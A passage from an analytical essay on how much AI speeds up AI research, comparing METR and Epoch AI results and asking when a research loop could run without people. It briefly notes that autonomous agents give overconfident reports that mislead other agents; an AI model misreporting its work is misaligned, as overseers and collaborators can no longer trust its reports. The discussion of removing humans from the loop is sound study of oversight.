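Timing and money also explain some of the difference. METR looked at Anthropic's internal models up to late October, while Epoch AI tested models that were already public. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much compute on their own AI as outsiders do. With that much compute, agents could try many more ideas than they could in a study with a budget of thousands of dollars. More attempts would help less with judgment, since somebody still has to pick out the ones that worked.

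METR may also have overestimated the acceleration or AI's share of it. If the true pace is 1.4 times the old one, and AI caused less than half of the increase, a good coding assistant could probably have produced AI's share, which leaves little to explain. Even the main estimate does not require an AI that can do research alone.

### What this means for a loop without people

While people set the direction of research, their speed limits the whole loop. Anthropic says its evidence points to compounding acceleration even if Claude never develops good research judgment. That seems right for as long as AI keeps taking over more of the remaining work, but the gains would have to level off once only the human part was left.

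Letting agents work without people would remove this limit, but for now it would probably slow research down, because the agents would choose weaker ideas and their overconfident reports would mislead other agents that built on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes help with research from evidence of a reliable, sustained and highly autonomous process of improvement. METR has found strong evidence that AI helps with research, but nobody has yet published evidence of such an autonomous process.

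The poor results of unaided research may not last long. Mythos Preview found twice as many of the five insights as Opus 4.6, and Claude has also become better at choosing what to do next. Both measures come from small tests, and neither shows how quickly models are getting better at judging a result that has no score. Measuring that would require repeating the study by Kirgis and colleagues every few months with new unpublished questions and outside judges. A company could run a similar test on its own work by giving the same agents the same compute with and without a researcher in charge. If the researcher's presence made less and less difference, the loop would be approaching the point where it could run without people.

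People are likely to hand over whole areas of AI research where a program can check the results, such as making training code run faster, well before they hand over the design of learning algorithms. One process of this kind already transfers improvements in the software around a model into the model itself. Zinner and Beacon Bot describe an experiment in which researchers let a small model retry tasks it had failed, with different prompts and tools, then trained it on its successes. Its success rate on a set of multi-step computer tasks rose from about 40% to 62% without the extra help, compared with 53% after ordinary training. The researchers designed the training procedure and used the benchmark to determine what counted as success.

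A loop confined to such tasks could run without people and still be local, even within AI research. It might make training far cheaper, which would let a company train larger models or run more experiments. But people would still have to decide what the next model should learn and judge whether it had.
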